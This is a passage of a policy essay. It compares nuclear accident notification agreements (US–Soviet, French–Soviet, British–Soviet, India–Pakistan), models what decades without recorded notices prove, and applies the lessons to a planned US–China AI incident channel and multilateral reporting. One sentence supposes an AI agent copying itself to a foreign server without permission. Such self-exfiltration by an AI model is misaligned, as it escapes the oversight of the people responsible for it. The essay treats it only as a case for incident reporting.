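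The UK Government's *Agreement on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and Exchange of Information* (1990) goes further than the convention by requiring each country to notify the other directly of any accident on its territory that could affect the other's safety. The convention lets a country rely on the IAEA to pass the message on. Under the agreement, each government names the authorities that will exchange these messages. The agreement does not mention the hotline between the two leaders.

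Article 3 covers the accidents for which the convention makes reporting optional. The two governments say they "are prepared to notify each other" of these as soon as possible, if the country where the accident happened judges that it could affect safety in the other. This is weaker than the duty to report reactor accidents, but it puts into a signed treaty what each government had promised separately in 1986. The article presumably covers accidents with weapons, since both governments had said they would report military accidents.

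If a Soviet warhead had burned upwind of Britain, the Soviet Union might therefore have had to send two messages, one over the hotline under the 1977 accident agreement and another between the nuclear safety authorities under the 1990 agreement, which leaves earlier agreements unchanged. The second message would have been more useful to British officials deciding whether to keep people indoors.

Article 4 goes furthest beyond the convention. If either country measures an exceptional rise in radiation that does not come from its own facilities, it must tell the other and keep it informed. The duty falls on the country that detects the problem, as it does for unidentified objects on radar under Article 3 of the 1971 US–Soviet agreement. This would help when nobody admits to causing a radioactive cloud, because a Soviet reading could help British scientists trace the source. The Soviet Union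 would have to report any exceptional rise, even a harmless one.

The rest of the agreement is about preparing for accidents. Each side was to send yearly information on all its civil nuclear power plants and much fuller details of four reactors, including drawings, cooling systems, emergency plans and unplanned shutdowns that might affect safety. The British reactors were at Wylfa, Heysham, Dungeness and Dounreay. Two of the Soviet reactors were at Novovoronezh, one was near Leningrad and one was at Rovno. British experts who heard of an accident at one of these Soviet reactors would already know the reactor's type and roughly what it might release.

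The 1990 agreement suggests that the existing conventions were not enough, at least for countries willing to exchange drawings of their reactors, although India told Pakistan in 2012 that they were. But such detailed arrangements can quickly become outdated. Rovno is in Ukraine, which became independent in 1991, and Moscow could then no longer promise information about a reactor there.

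## How the four agreements compare, and what the lack of recorded use shows

The four accident agreements share a purpose and much of their wording, but they differ in which accidents a government must report and in how long they last.

| | US–Soviet, 1971 | French–Soviet, 1976 | British–Soviet, 1977 | India–Pakistan, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation | Accidental or unexplained incident that could make one of the parties' own weapons explode | "Accidental release" of a nuclear weapon, in a minister's words | Accident relating to nuclear weapons |
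| Threshold | Could create a risk of nuclear war | Could seem likely to harm the other country | Ministers gave none | Risk of nuclear war, or of fallout harming both sides; must also affect the other side's safety or security |
| Warning-system clause | Yes | None | Ministers mentioned none | None |
| Launch notice | Yes, for launches towards the other party | None | None | None; a separate 2005 agreement covers ballistic missile tests |
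| Channel | Washington–Moscow hotline | Élysée–Kremlin hotline | London–Moscow hotline | Hotlines between foreign secretaries and between DGMOs |
| Confidentiality | None | None | Ministers mentioned none | No disclosure to third parties without consent, except on environment, health or safety |
| Duration | Unlimited | No end date | Ministers still listed it in 1988 | Five years, renewable |

The British column is the least certain, because it mostly follows ministers' loose descriptions in Parliament.

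### What negotiators kept and what they dropped

Negotiators kept the safeguards pledge almost word for word, which was easy because it required nothing new. In 1971 the Americans and Soviets each promised to maintain and improve "organizational and technical arrangements" against accidents, "as it deems necessary". Both phrases reappear in the French–Soviet letters that SIPRI reprints and in the 2007 India–Pakistan text from India's Ministry of External Affairs.

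Each later agreement also kept the duty to notify "immediately" and the promise to avoid actions that the other side might misread.

The launch notice and the warning-system clause disappeared. This is partly due to local circumstances, such as the 2005 agreement on missile tests in South Asia. But they were also the two most demanding duties in the 1971 text. The launch notice was the only duty likely to apply in an ordinary year, and the warning-system clause required officers to admit that their own radar might have failed.

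The launch notice spread much further outside the accident agreements, through separate two-party agreements and the Hague Code of Conduct. Rules for launches are easier to write because the government chooses the date, can fill in a form beforehand and knows that foreign radar will probably see the missile. A government can't schedule an accident and may be able to hide one.

The Indian and Pakistani drafters of the 2007 text almost certainly worked from the 1971 US–Soviet agreement, because the two share details that the French letters lack. The 1971 agreement requires the owner of a weapon to take "necessary measures" to disarm or destroy it after an incident. The French letters have no such duty, but the 2007 text requires "necessary measures" to limit the radiological consequences. It also allows consultations on implementation and amendments, as Article 7 of the 1971 agreement does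 and the letters do not. Besides the phrase they borrowed from the 1986 convention, the drafters may have taken its word "forthwith" for the follow-up message.

Because each pair made its own agreement, it could edit the text in this way. India and Pakistan could add provisions on fallout and confidentiality, and a five-year term, without asking Washington or Moscow. States that join a finished treaty rarely have that chance. SIPRI complained in 1978 that the Geneva disarmament conference, with about 30 members, often gave other governments completed treaties "practically on a take-it-or-leave-it basis".

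### How the design spread

Political scientists call the spread of a policy or treaty design from one set of states to others "diffusion", and commonly divide it into four mechanisms:

- Learning: a government adopts a design because it has seen the design work elsewhere.
- Imitation: it adopts the design because states it respects or resembles have done so, whatever the results.
- Pressure: a stronger state or an international body pushes it to adopt the design.
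- Competition: it adopts the design to avoid losing ground to a rival, as when governments sign investment treaties because other countries courting the same companies have signed them.

Learning, imitation, pressure and competition should each leave different evidence. A government that learns from earlier agreements will study their results and change the terms that don't suit it, while one that imitates is more likely to copy those terms too. Pressure usually leaves a record of threats or offers in the diplomatic files. If governments were competing, we would expect their officials to have worried about what a rival had gained.

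Kissinger wrote in a message, filed with Sonnenfeldt's memorandum, that Moscow had wanted other states to join the 1971 agreement. This is good evidence that the Soviet Union sponsored the spread of these agreements. The result by 1977 was a set of two-party agreements, each with the Soviet Union as one of the parties.

Sponsorship is a weaker form of influence than pressure, however. No known document shows Moscow threatening or rewarding France or Britain, and the French raised the subject themselves in 1972. If Soviet lawyers brought the 1971 agreement to every negotiation, the French and British versions would also have been similar even if neither government had influenced the other.

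Britain did study the French agreement, or at least ministers promised Allaun in Hansard that they would.

It is less clear what British officials could have learned. No French or Soviet accident notice became public in the fifteen months before Britain signed, so unless the French government shared secret information, they had no evidence that the agreement had prevented a misunderstanding. They could learn that the Soviet government was willing to sign, that the text restricted no weapons and that France had come to no harm. This helped them judge the drawbacks of an agreement, but they still had to guess at its benefits.

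Imitation explains some of what learning does not. France described itself in the letters as a nuclear power with special responsibilities, which suggests that it wanted the kind of agreement the superpowers had. Allaun asked for Britain to have an agreement like France's.

India and Pakistan adapted the design most, which suggests learning. They combined two models and added a test of security implications that neither contained. But they kept the odd phrase about fallout harming "both sides" from their own Lahore memorandum, so they did not rethink every line. Outside pressure played some part in getting them to talk, as the UN Security Council urged them to resume their dialogue on peace and security after their 1998 nuclear tests. But no outside government is known to have dictated the text, and they took eight years after Lahore to sign it.

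Competition explains the spread of these agreements least, because a government's obvious rival is the other signatory, and both make the same promise. France and Britain may have competed for standing as nuclear powers, but none of the British answers mentions this.

Four agreements are too few to separate these mechanisms with much confidence, especially since an explanation of the spread must also cover the states that did not sign. China had an American offer, and the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Letter dated 2 August 1976* (1976) lists a Chinese version of the French–Soviet text, but China signed no such agreement. The design did not spread between 1977 and 2007, and no new pair is known to have adopted it since.

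The relationship between two rivals may matter more than whether they have an earlier agreement to copy. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) compares three American attempts at nuclear cooperation with the Soviet Union. Moscow rejected Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that each side let the other photograph it from the air. A halt to nuclear testing lasted from 1958 to 1961. A 1964–66 understanding on NATO's nuclear arrangements succeeded and opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. McDonnell concluded that such cooperation is more likely to begin and last when neither side expects to gain an advantage over the other, leaders take a long view and cheating is hard to hide.

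Accident agreements meet the first of those conditions well, but a government can hide a damaged warhead much more easily than a nuclear test. No government has publicly renounced an accident agreement, though this ought to make them fragile. One reason may be that hiding an accident brings little lasting military advantage, so the other side has less to fear from it. Another may be that nobody can see a breach. Everyone knew the halt to testing was over when Moscow resumed tests in September 1961, but an accident agreement could stay on a government's list of treaties for decades after officials had stopped honouring it.

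### Four explanations for the missing notices

There is no public record of an accident notice under the French, British or India–Pakistan agreement. The US–Soviet record is slightly fuller. In October 1986 a Soviet missile submarine, K-219, caught fire off Bermuda, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, informed President Reagan within about a day. Article 2 of the 1971 agreement calls for that kind of message, though Soviet officials may not have had the article in mind.

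There may have been nothing to report under the other three agreements. Their thresholds are high, and some dangerous practices ended before they began. The United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air on routine alert in 1968, after the crashes at Palomares and Thule. The 1977 SIPRI yearbook lists American and Soviet nuclear weapon accidents, but for Britain and France it lists only "incidents", a separate category.

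Another possibility is that governments sent notices and kept them secret. Hotline messages are private, and the 2007 agreement restricts what each side can pass on. A government that receives a notice also has reason to keep it secret, since publicity could discourage the other side from sending another.

A government may also have had an accident and honestly judged that it fell below the threshold. If that judgement was reasonable, the government complied with the agreement even though it told nobody.

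The remaining explanation is non-compliance, meaning that an accident met the threshold for reporting but the responsible government did not report it. Its leaders may have chosen to hide the accident, or they may never have heard of it, as de Gaulle apparently never heard about the pilot who took off from Orange with a nuclear weapon.

All four explanations fit an empty public record. To tell them apart, a historian would need one country's accident files and the other's log of incoming messages. If the files described a serious accident and the log contained no message about it, then the first country either honestly judged that it didn't have to report the accident or breached the agreement. If the log did contain a message, it would show that the country had reported the accident without making the report public.

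### How much silence proves

A simple calculation shows when silence is informative. It compares a working agreement with a dead one, using three assumptions:

- Assumption A: qualifying events happen independently and at a steady average rate, with *λ* of them expected in 50 years.
- Assumption B: under a working agreement the responsible government reports every qualifying event, and under a dead one it reports none.
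- Assumption C: each report has the same chance, *p*, of becoming public, regardless of what happens to the others.

Under assumption A, the chance of exactly *k* events in 50 years is *e*<sup>−*λ*</sup>*λ*<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*!. The chance that all *k* reports stay secret is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Multiplying these and adding up the results for every possible *k* gives the chance that a working agreement leaves no public trace:

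*P*(no public report) = *e*<sup>−*λp*</sup>

For a dead agreement the chance is 1, because there are no reports to leak.

Suppose that an average of 0.5 events is expected over 50 years, the age of the French–Soviet letters, and that a fifth of reports become public. The chance that a working agreement produces no public reports is then *e*<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 0.90, so their absence hardly helps to distinguish a working agreement from one that no longer works. With five expected events and half the reports made public, the chance falls to about 0.08, and the absence of public reports becomes strong evidence that the agreement no longer works.

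The last column of the table shows the effect on someone who begins by giving the agreement a 50 per cent chance of working.

| Events expected in 50 years | Share of reports made public | Chance of silence if the agreement works | Chance that it works, after 50 silent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One fifth | 0.90 | 48% |
| 0.5 | One half | 0.78 | 44% |
| 5 | One fifth | 0.37 | 27% |
| 5 | One half | 0.08 | 8% |

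These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real values. The top row probably fits France best, because France has a small arsenal, a high threshold for reporting and strict secrecy laws. The United States in the 1960s was very different, with accidents at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule within eight years, a rate that would produce about 19 in half a century. But those bombers were flying under rules that no longer apply, and it is doubtful that all three accidents could have created a risk of nuclear war.

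Combining the three agreements with no recorded use adds only a little evidence. By 2026 they had been in place for 50, 49 and 19 years, or 118 years in all, if the India–Pakistan agreement never lapsed. At the rates in the top row, the chance that three working agreements would have no recorded use over that time is still about 0.79.

Assumption B is the least realistic of the three. A government might reliably report a missile that everyone can see but keep quiet about a fire in a remote depot. If it reported half of all qualifying events, the chance of no public notice in the top row would rise from 0.90 to 0.95. Fifty years without a public notice therefore cannot show whether a government reports all its accidents, half of them or none. Assumption C is also doubtful, because archives tend to release whole files at once, so several old notices could become public together.

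### A known accident without a prompt notice

The lack of recorded use is much more informative when outsiders learn of a qualifying accident from another source, such as wreckage, radiation or foreign radar, because they no longer have to guess how often accidents happen. Secrecy also matters less, because the other government knows whether it received a message and has good reason to complain if it didn't.

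Suppose a government would give prompt notice of an accident nine times out of ten if the agreement works. If the agreement does not work, a frightened government might still do so one time in ten. A failure to give prompt notice is then nine times as likely if the agreement does not work. One accident that comes to light without such notice would therefore lower the chance that the agreement works from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. With the figures in the top row of the table, it would take about 1,100 years without recorded use to lower the chance by as much.

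The accident has to fall under the agreement. India's two-day silence after its stray missile landed in Pakistan in 2022 is the closest public case, but the missile was not nuclear and the 2007 agreement may already have lapsed. The episode shows more about how the two governments behave after an embarrassing accident than about whether they would honour Article 2.

A prompt notice supports an agreement less strongly than a missing notice counts against it, because the government might have sent the notice anyway. Gorbachev had other reasons to tell Reagan about the K-219 fire. It came about five months after Chernobyl, when secrecy had badly damaged the Soviet Union's reputation, and a week before the two leaders were due to meet in Reykjavik. Suppose there was a 60 per cent chance that he would tell Reagan if the 1971 agreement was not working, and a 90 per cent chance if it was. For a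 reader who began by thinking the two equally likely, the message would raise the chance that the agreement was working from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent.

### Are unused agreements worth having?

An accident agreement could be useful even if nobody has ever sent a notice under it, because much of its value comes from preparation. Officials decide in advance which events call for a message and who should receive it, and they can practise sending one. The other side learns to expect such messages, so a sudden call about a lost missile may seem less like a trick.

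British experience provides some support for this view. Besides testing the hotline, Britain and the Soviet Union cited the accident agreement as one reason to upgrade the line, as FCDO's *Improvement of the Direct Communications Link* (1987) shows. They did so even though there are no known accident notices under the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise reaffirmed the 1971 agreement in the preamble to their 1988 agreement on missile launches.

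Alberque and colleagues find that modest, clearly defined agreements on launch notices have lasted, while more intrusive systems have failed. For example, disputes over missile defence and a lack of trust kept Washington and Moscow from opening their planned Joint Data Exchange Center. But officials send launch notices often and get used to each other's messages, while an accident agreement can go for decades without that practice. This evidence therefore supports modest agreements in general better than it supports unused ones.

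Sceptics can reply that the hotlines came first, that operators would have tested them anyway, and that governments would want to explain most of the accidents covered even if no agreement required it. On this view, the agreements were symbols of détente that let leaders announce progress without giving up any weapons.

Some people at the time saw arms control in general this way. Frank Barnaby, SIPRI's director, wrote in the preface to the 1977 yearbook that fifteen years of negotiations had "totally disillusioned" those who expected step-by-step disarmament. He quoted Alva Myrdal, a former Swedish disarmament negotiator, who called the term "arms control" "nothing but a euphemism". An accident agreement is open to this complaint because it removes no weapons. But a mistaken launch can start a war whether arsenals are growing or shrinking, so it is fairer to judge the agreement by whether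 it makes such a mistake less likely.

A more serious objection is that a symbolic agreement can create false confidence. In Hansard (1982), the defence minister Peter Blaker used the arrangements with Moscow to reassure MPs worried about accidents. The tests he cited may have shown only that the communications line worked.

The sceptics are probably right that the texts alone add little. Their case is weaker where governments practise sending warnings, and outsiders can check practice more easily than secret accident notices. The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea provides for a yearly meeting on how it is working. The American, French and South Asian accident agreements have no such requirement. Their signatories could hold a yearly exercise in which duty officers receive a mock report of a burning warhead and must get a message to the right person in the other capital. This would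 expose an out-of-date telephone number, or a general who refuses to act without written approval, before either could delay a real warning.

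## Reporting AI incidents among more than two countries

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By late November 2026, neither country was known to have announced that the channel was working or to have published rules for using it. The nuclear agreements settled the trigger, the threshold, the channel and the duration, while the United States and China have so far settled only that there will be a channel.

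### From the Beijing summit to the November talks

President Trump visited China on 13–15 May 2026. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that he and President Xi had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on the summit, points out that the two sides had not formally discussed AI risks since May 2024.

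US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Washington kept its chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

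Xi then came to Washington for a state visit, and on 26 September both governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions of the announcement, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

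The channel was still unfinished in November. Bessent told an American audience that the two countries were establishing a direct link for prompt warnings about serious incidents, according to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), includes Xi's call for coordination on AI's security risks but nothing about the channel. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would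 work.

The US and Chinese governments had promised another round of their AI dialogue in November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled, and it isn't yet clear whether it took place or what was decided. The published statements don't oblige either country to report anything.

Holding the AI talks as part of trade consultations is a weakness. China's commerce ministry described the September meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit, the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If the incident channel stays attached to the trade talks, a tariff dispute could close it.

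### Two proposals for the missing rules

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, have drafted two plans that would cover much of what the governments left out.

Elmgren and Koh published the narrower plan, a set of provisional recommendations, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* after the May summit. They define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. A model that slowly gets worse at its job would not count. Their examples are an autonomous system that malfunctions, the theft and spread of a leading model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a compromised system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries.

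Elmgren and Koh want a new channel because the existing ones are slow, lack staff who understand AI and tend to fail when relations are bad. Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after American and Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. They would therefore have civilian agencies run the new channel. The State Department, which already runs the American nuclear risk reduction centre, would lead on the American side. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main point of contact with AI developers, would supply the technical knowledge. In China, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI, or the Cyberspace Administration would lead so that warnings reached experts sooner.

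Officials would send factual, technical information on a standard form. A three-tier framework would govern when and how they used the channel, and they would exchange routine messages to keep it working. Sending a notice would be voluntary. Officials would not use the channel to assign blame or trade intelligence, and the two governments would deal elsewhere with incidents that were clearly hostile acts by a state.

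That last exclusion is reasonable in principle but hard to apply in the first hours of an incident, when nobody knows who is responsible. An official who waited to rule out a foreign intelligence service would send the warning too late for it to be of much use. The rules would have to let officials give notice while the cause was still unknown, as the 1971 nuclear agreement does for "unexplained" incidents.

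In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body built around such a channel. It would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cyber-security specialists, covering both military and civilian matters. But existing defence links would handle incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as a drone straying off course.

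The review after each incident is an improvement, since none of the four nuclear accident agreements requires one. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, on which Godek and Elmgren base their design, is less reassuring. Under it, the American and Chinese militaries discuss encounters at sea, but China cancelled the meetings in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Civilian agencies offer only limited protection against such cancellations, because China suspended climate talks at the same time.

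Chinese commentary suggests a disagreement over how binding the rules should be. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that there had been too little time in September for details. It wanted the November round to settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what should happen if it doesn't. Elmgren and Koh's voluntary channel has no penalty for failing to report. The nuclear agreements have none either, but they do create a duty to report.

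### Efforts to include more countries

George Chen, a consultant quoted by ABC News, thinks the US–China mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". Several governments have begun work without waiting for it.

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The companies' signatures still matter because a French official might now hear of an incident at an American developer without relying on the US government to report it.

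Britain proposes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover disclosure of risks and incidents, human oversight and independent checks. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so it is a more promising forum than Paris for including them. A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Neither proposal yet has a text that specifies what a duty officer should report.

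China says it favours the wider approach. Two days after the September announcement, its foreign ministry stressed the central role of the United Nations in governing AI, while promising to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, one of the experts in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, argues that AI governance cannot become a closed club of a few technological powers. At the Shenzhen summit, by contrast, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's position resembles the Soviet one in 1971, when Moscow wanted an accident agreement that other countries could join and Washington did not.

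### One attack, three designs

Elmgren and Koh would limit their channel to the United States and China because the two countries lead in advanced AI and because fewer parties means fewer competing agendas. But in their own example, a compromised system attacks several countries, and most of the victims would be outside the channel. That example is a good case for comparing the alternatives.

Suppose an American company sells an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) to manage industrial equipment. Criminals hijack it and use it to attack power grids in the United States, China, Britain, France, India and Brazil. Indian engineers notice the attack first. The company discovers the hijacking two hours later.

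The six governments need to know that an attack is under way and what it looks like, which India knows. They also need to know that criminals, not the American government, are behind it, and how to shut the agent down. The company learns these last two things before any government does, and Washington learns them from the company.

If every pair has a separate agreement, the six countries need 15 agreements, and ten countries would need 45. India has to send five warnings. If one team drafts and clears them in turn, at half an hour each, the last government is warned after two and a half hours, and India would probably leave China until last. Washington then has to do the same with what the company has told it. The advantage is that each message can suit its reader, so the Americans could send Britain a full technical description and send China only enough to protect its grid. But all 15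 agreements are unlikely to be made. Only four of the 36 pairs of nuclear-armed countries ever agreed to report nuclear accidents to each other, and for AI incidents even the United States and China have only a promise.

In a hub-and-spoke arrangement with Washington at the centre, the six countries need five agreements, and ten would need nine. India warns Washington after half an hour, and Washington can warn the other four half an hour later, adding whatever the company has found. This works only if the hub has a duty to pass warnings on. Moscow had no such duty under the nuclear agreements, so a French notice would have gone no further than the Kremlin. The hub also learns about weak points in every other country's grid. Washington is an awkward hub in this case because the agent is American. Chinese officials would have to rely on the government they suspected to tell them that the attack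 was a crime and not an American operation.

An open treaty with a central office, like the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, needs one text and one link per country. India sends a single message and the office forwards it to every member, again within about an hour. A seventh country that the agent has not yet reached also gets the warning in time to disconnect its equipment. But India would say less, because every member, including Pakistan if it had joined, would learn that India's grid was failing. India might also wait to report until power was restored. Someone would also have to create the office. The IAEA already existed in 1986 and had nuclear experts on its staff, but no comparable body for AI is ready to take on the work.

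| | Separate pairs | Hub-and-spoke | Open treaty with central office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links for six countries | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| Links for ten countries | 45 | 9 | 10 |
| Messages needed for all six to share one finding each | 30 | 10 | 12 |
| The same for ten countries | 90 | 18 | 20 |
| Last of the other five hears India's warning | 2½ hours | 1 hour if the hub must relay it, otherwise perhaps never | 1 hour |
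| Countries outside the original group | Hear nothing | Hear nothing | Hear at the same time if they are members |

The half-hour is only an assumption, and a government with enough staff could send all its warnings at once. But more staff would not help where two countries have no agreement, which is the larger problem with relying on agreements between pairs of countries.

Governments could combine the two designs. A short alert through a central office would reach everyone who might be in danger, and the United States and China could use their own channel for details that neither would share with a hundred governments. Nuclear powers have a similar combination, since most belong to the 1986 convention and a few pairs also have accident agreements. But an AI incident like this one would require both messages at once.

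### Letting other countries in

The 1971 agreement had no accession clause, so France and Britain had to negotiate their own agreements. If the United States and China put their channel in writing, a clause admitting new members with the consent of both would spare other countries from having to do the same. Elmgren and Koh leave room for broader participation later but do not propose a procedure for it.

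Such a clause could make officials less frank. A Chinese official might be willing to tell Washington about a runaway model but not want Tokyo or New Delhi to read the same message. Requiring both governments' consent would also let Beijing block Japan and Washington block Russia, so the agreement might end up with no new members. The clause still seems worth having, because it has no effect until both governments agree to use it.

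Countries can copy a published agreement even if they can't join it, as happened with the 1971 agreement. Britain and India, for example, could copy a US–China form for reporting AI incidents, but only if Washington and Beijing publish more than the single sentence each has released so far.

Drafters who copy an earlier agreement can carry over bad wording, as India and Pakistan did. If two countries with leading AI developers write the original, their rules might suit governments that expect to send warnings, while Brazil, which would mostly receive them, would want a right to have its questions answered. Changing the copied text is also more of a problem than it was for nuclear accidents, where a French notice to Moscow never had to match an Indian notice to Pakistan. Investigators of an attack affecting six countries have to combine six reports, which is much faster if every report uses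 the same terms.

It would therefore help if every country used the same form, even if the agreements around it differed. Elmgren and Koh suggest drawing on a reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does not include China. Cai warns that China would not accept frameworks that the United States defined alone, and may object to an OECD one on similar grounds. American and Chinese experts could avoid this objection by drafting the form together.

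### What to report and who may see it

The nuclear agreements set such a high threshold for reporting that decades without a message are almost no evidence of whether they work. An AI agreement with a lower threshold would produce enough messages to show whether it worked, and would give officials practice in using it.

Elmgren and Koh's definition sets a fairly high threshold, because the incident must endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response. An agent that copied itself to a server abroad without permission would not qualify if engineers deleted it an hour later, before it had done any harm, even though other governments would want to know about it. A newly stolen set of weights might not qualify either, because the thieves have not yet endangered anyone, although theft is one of Elmgren and Koh's own examples. Changing "endangers" to "could endanger" would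 bring in both cases, just as the 1971 agreement covers a detonation that is only possible.

Setting the reporting threshold too low would also do harm. Companies would tell their own government less if it passed on every fault to a foreign rival, and a serious warning could get lost among trivial ones. Two levels of reporting would reduce the problem. Governments could send a written summary of minor incidents every few months and keep immediate notices for events that could do serious damage abroad.

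The India–Pakistan secrecy rule, which has an exception for health and safety, is the best precedent for confidentiality. Under a similar rule, Britain could warn Brazil of a danger to Brazil's power grid even if the United States had shared the news in confidence.

But unlike information about fallout, information about an AI attack can help attackers as well as defenders. If the American notice includes how the agent gets past a grid's defences, anyone who reads it before engineers fix the fault can use the same method. Cyber-security teams deal with this by labelling each message with a colour that shows how widely the recipient may share it. Governments could borrow the system, but a label would not stop an intelligence service from using what it had read. Washington would probably send Beijing only the details it could tolerate being used against the United States, and in some incidents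 there would be very few of these.

The members of an AI channel could keep their notices secret but publish the number they had sent in the past year, so that outsiders could tell whether the channel was in use. India and Pakistan similarly announce their yearly exchange of nuclear lists while keeping the lists themselves secret.

### Keeping the channel in use

The India–Pakistan accident agreement may have lapsed in 2022 because both governments had to act to renew it. An AI agreement should renew automatically unless a party objects, as the India–Pakistan agreement on missile tests does. Elmgren and Koh also ask for provisions on renewal, mainly to show that both governments intend to keep investing in the channel.

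Automatic renewal suits missile agreements better than AI agreements, because a definition of a ballistic missile stays accurate for decades, while a definition of a dangerous AI system may be out of date within two years. An AI agreement that renewed automatically could require notices about systems that nobody used any more. One solution is to make the duty to notify permanent and put the definitions in an annex that experts revise every year. Each government would then have a yearly chance to ask for something in return for accepting the revision, such as looser controls on chips. That risk is tolerable if the old annex stays in force until the governments agree on a new one.

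Drills are the cheapest of these measures. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, another of the Chinese experts in the newsletter, proposes that the two countries hold joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. Officials could start with a simulated attack on a third country's railways and time how long a message takes to get from a company's night shift to someone in the other capital who understands it.

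An exercise also shows each side how quickly the other notices an attack and who makes its decisions, which both militaries would regard as useful intelligence. Parallel exercises, in which each government runs the same scenario at home and shares only the time its message took, would reveal less. Drills can find practical faults, such as a wrong telephone number or a form that nobody can translate, but getting an unwilling government to answer requires a political solution. According to India, Pakistan rebuffed its call in May 2025 even though the two armies used their hotline regularly.

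### Where the nuclear comparison weakens

Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build and run most advanced AI systems. A general who loses a warhead has a duty to tell the president, even if officers have not always done so, but a company that loses control of an AI agent may have a duty to its shareholders to keep quiet until its lawyers have investigated. A reporting agreement between the United States and China can therefore work only as well as the rules that make companies report to their own governments, and Elmgren and Koh concede that these are underdeveloped in both countries. They would start building the channel anyway, because it will take time. This is probably right, but without a domestic deadline for companies, a government could honestly promise "immediate" notice and still send it a week late.

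Some AI systems have no company watching them. Once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't see what people do with their copies or switch those copies off, so the first warning of an incident would have to come from a victim.

An AI incident can also threaten more countries than a nuclear accident. Nuclear accident agreements are mainly meant to keep one rival from misreading one event. Fallout can reach several countries, but the wind determines which ones, and forecasters can identify them within hours. A hijacked AI agent can attack any network it can reach, in any order, so officials required to notify "the other party", or even "the states that may be affected", would not know whom to call. This is a reason to have a central office that alerts all its members.

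An AI incident can cross borders without any state having acted, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. A stray missile comes from a state's arsenal, and that state can explain what happened. If criminals are running an American AI agent on rented computers in three countries, the US government may know little more than anyone else, and its denial would sound much like the one it would give if it had ordered the attack. Suspicion may also last longer, because a government that finds an intruder in its power grid can't be sure that a second one isn't hidden there, whereas a missile launch becomes easier to accept as an accident once no others have followed.

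The most useful nuclear precedents here are the two clauses that require whichever country detects a problem to report it. One is the 1971 agreement's clause on warning systems, and the other is the 1990 British–Soviet agreement's clause on unexplained radiation. An AI version would require any government that detected an agent attacking networks across borders to report it without waiting to learn whose agent it was. In the six-country attack, this duty would fall on India two hours before the American company knew anything was wrong. Governments that copied the French–Soviet letters or the India–Pakistan agreement for AI would leave out this duty.
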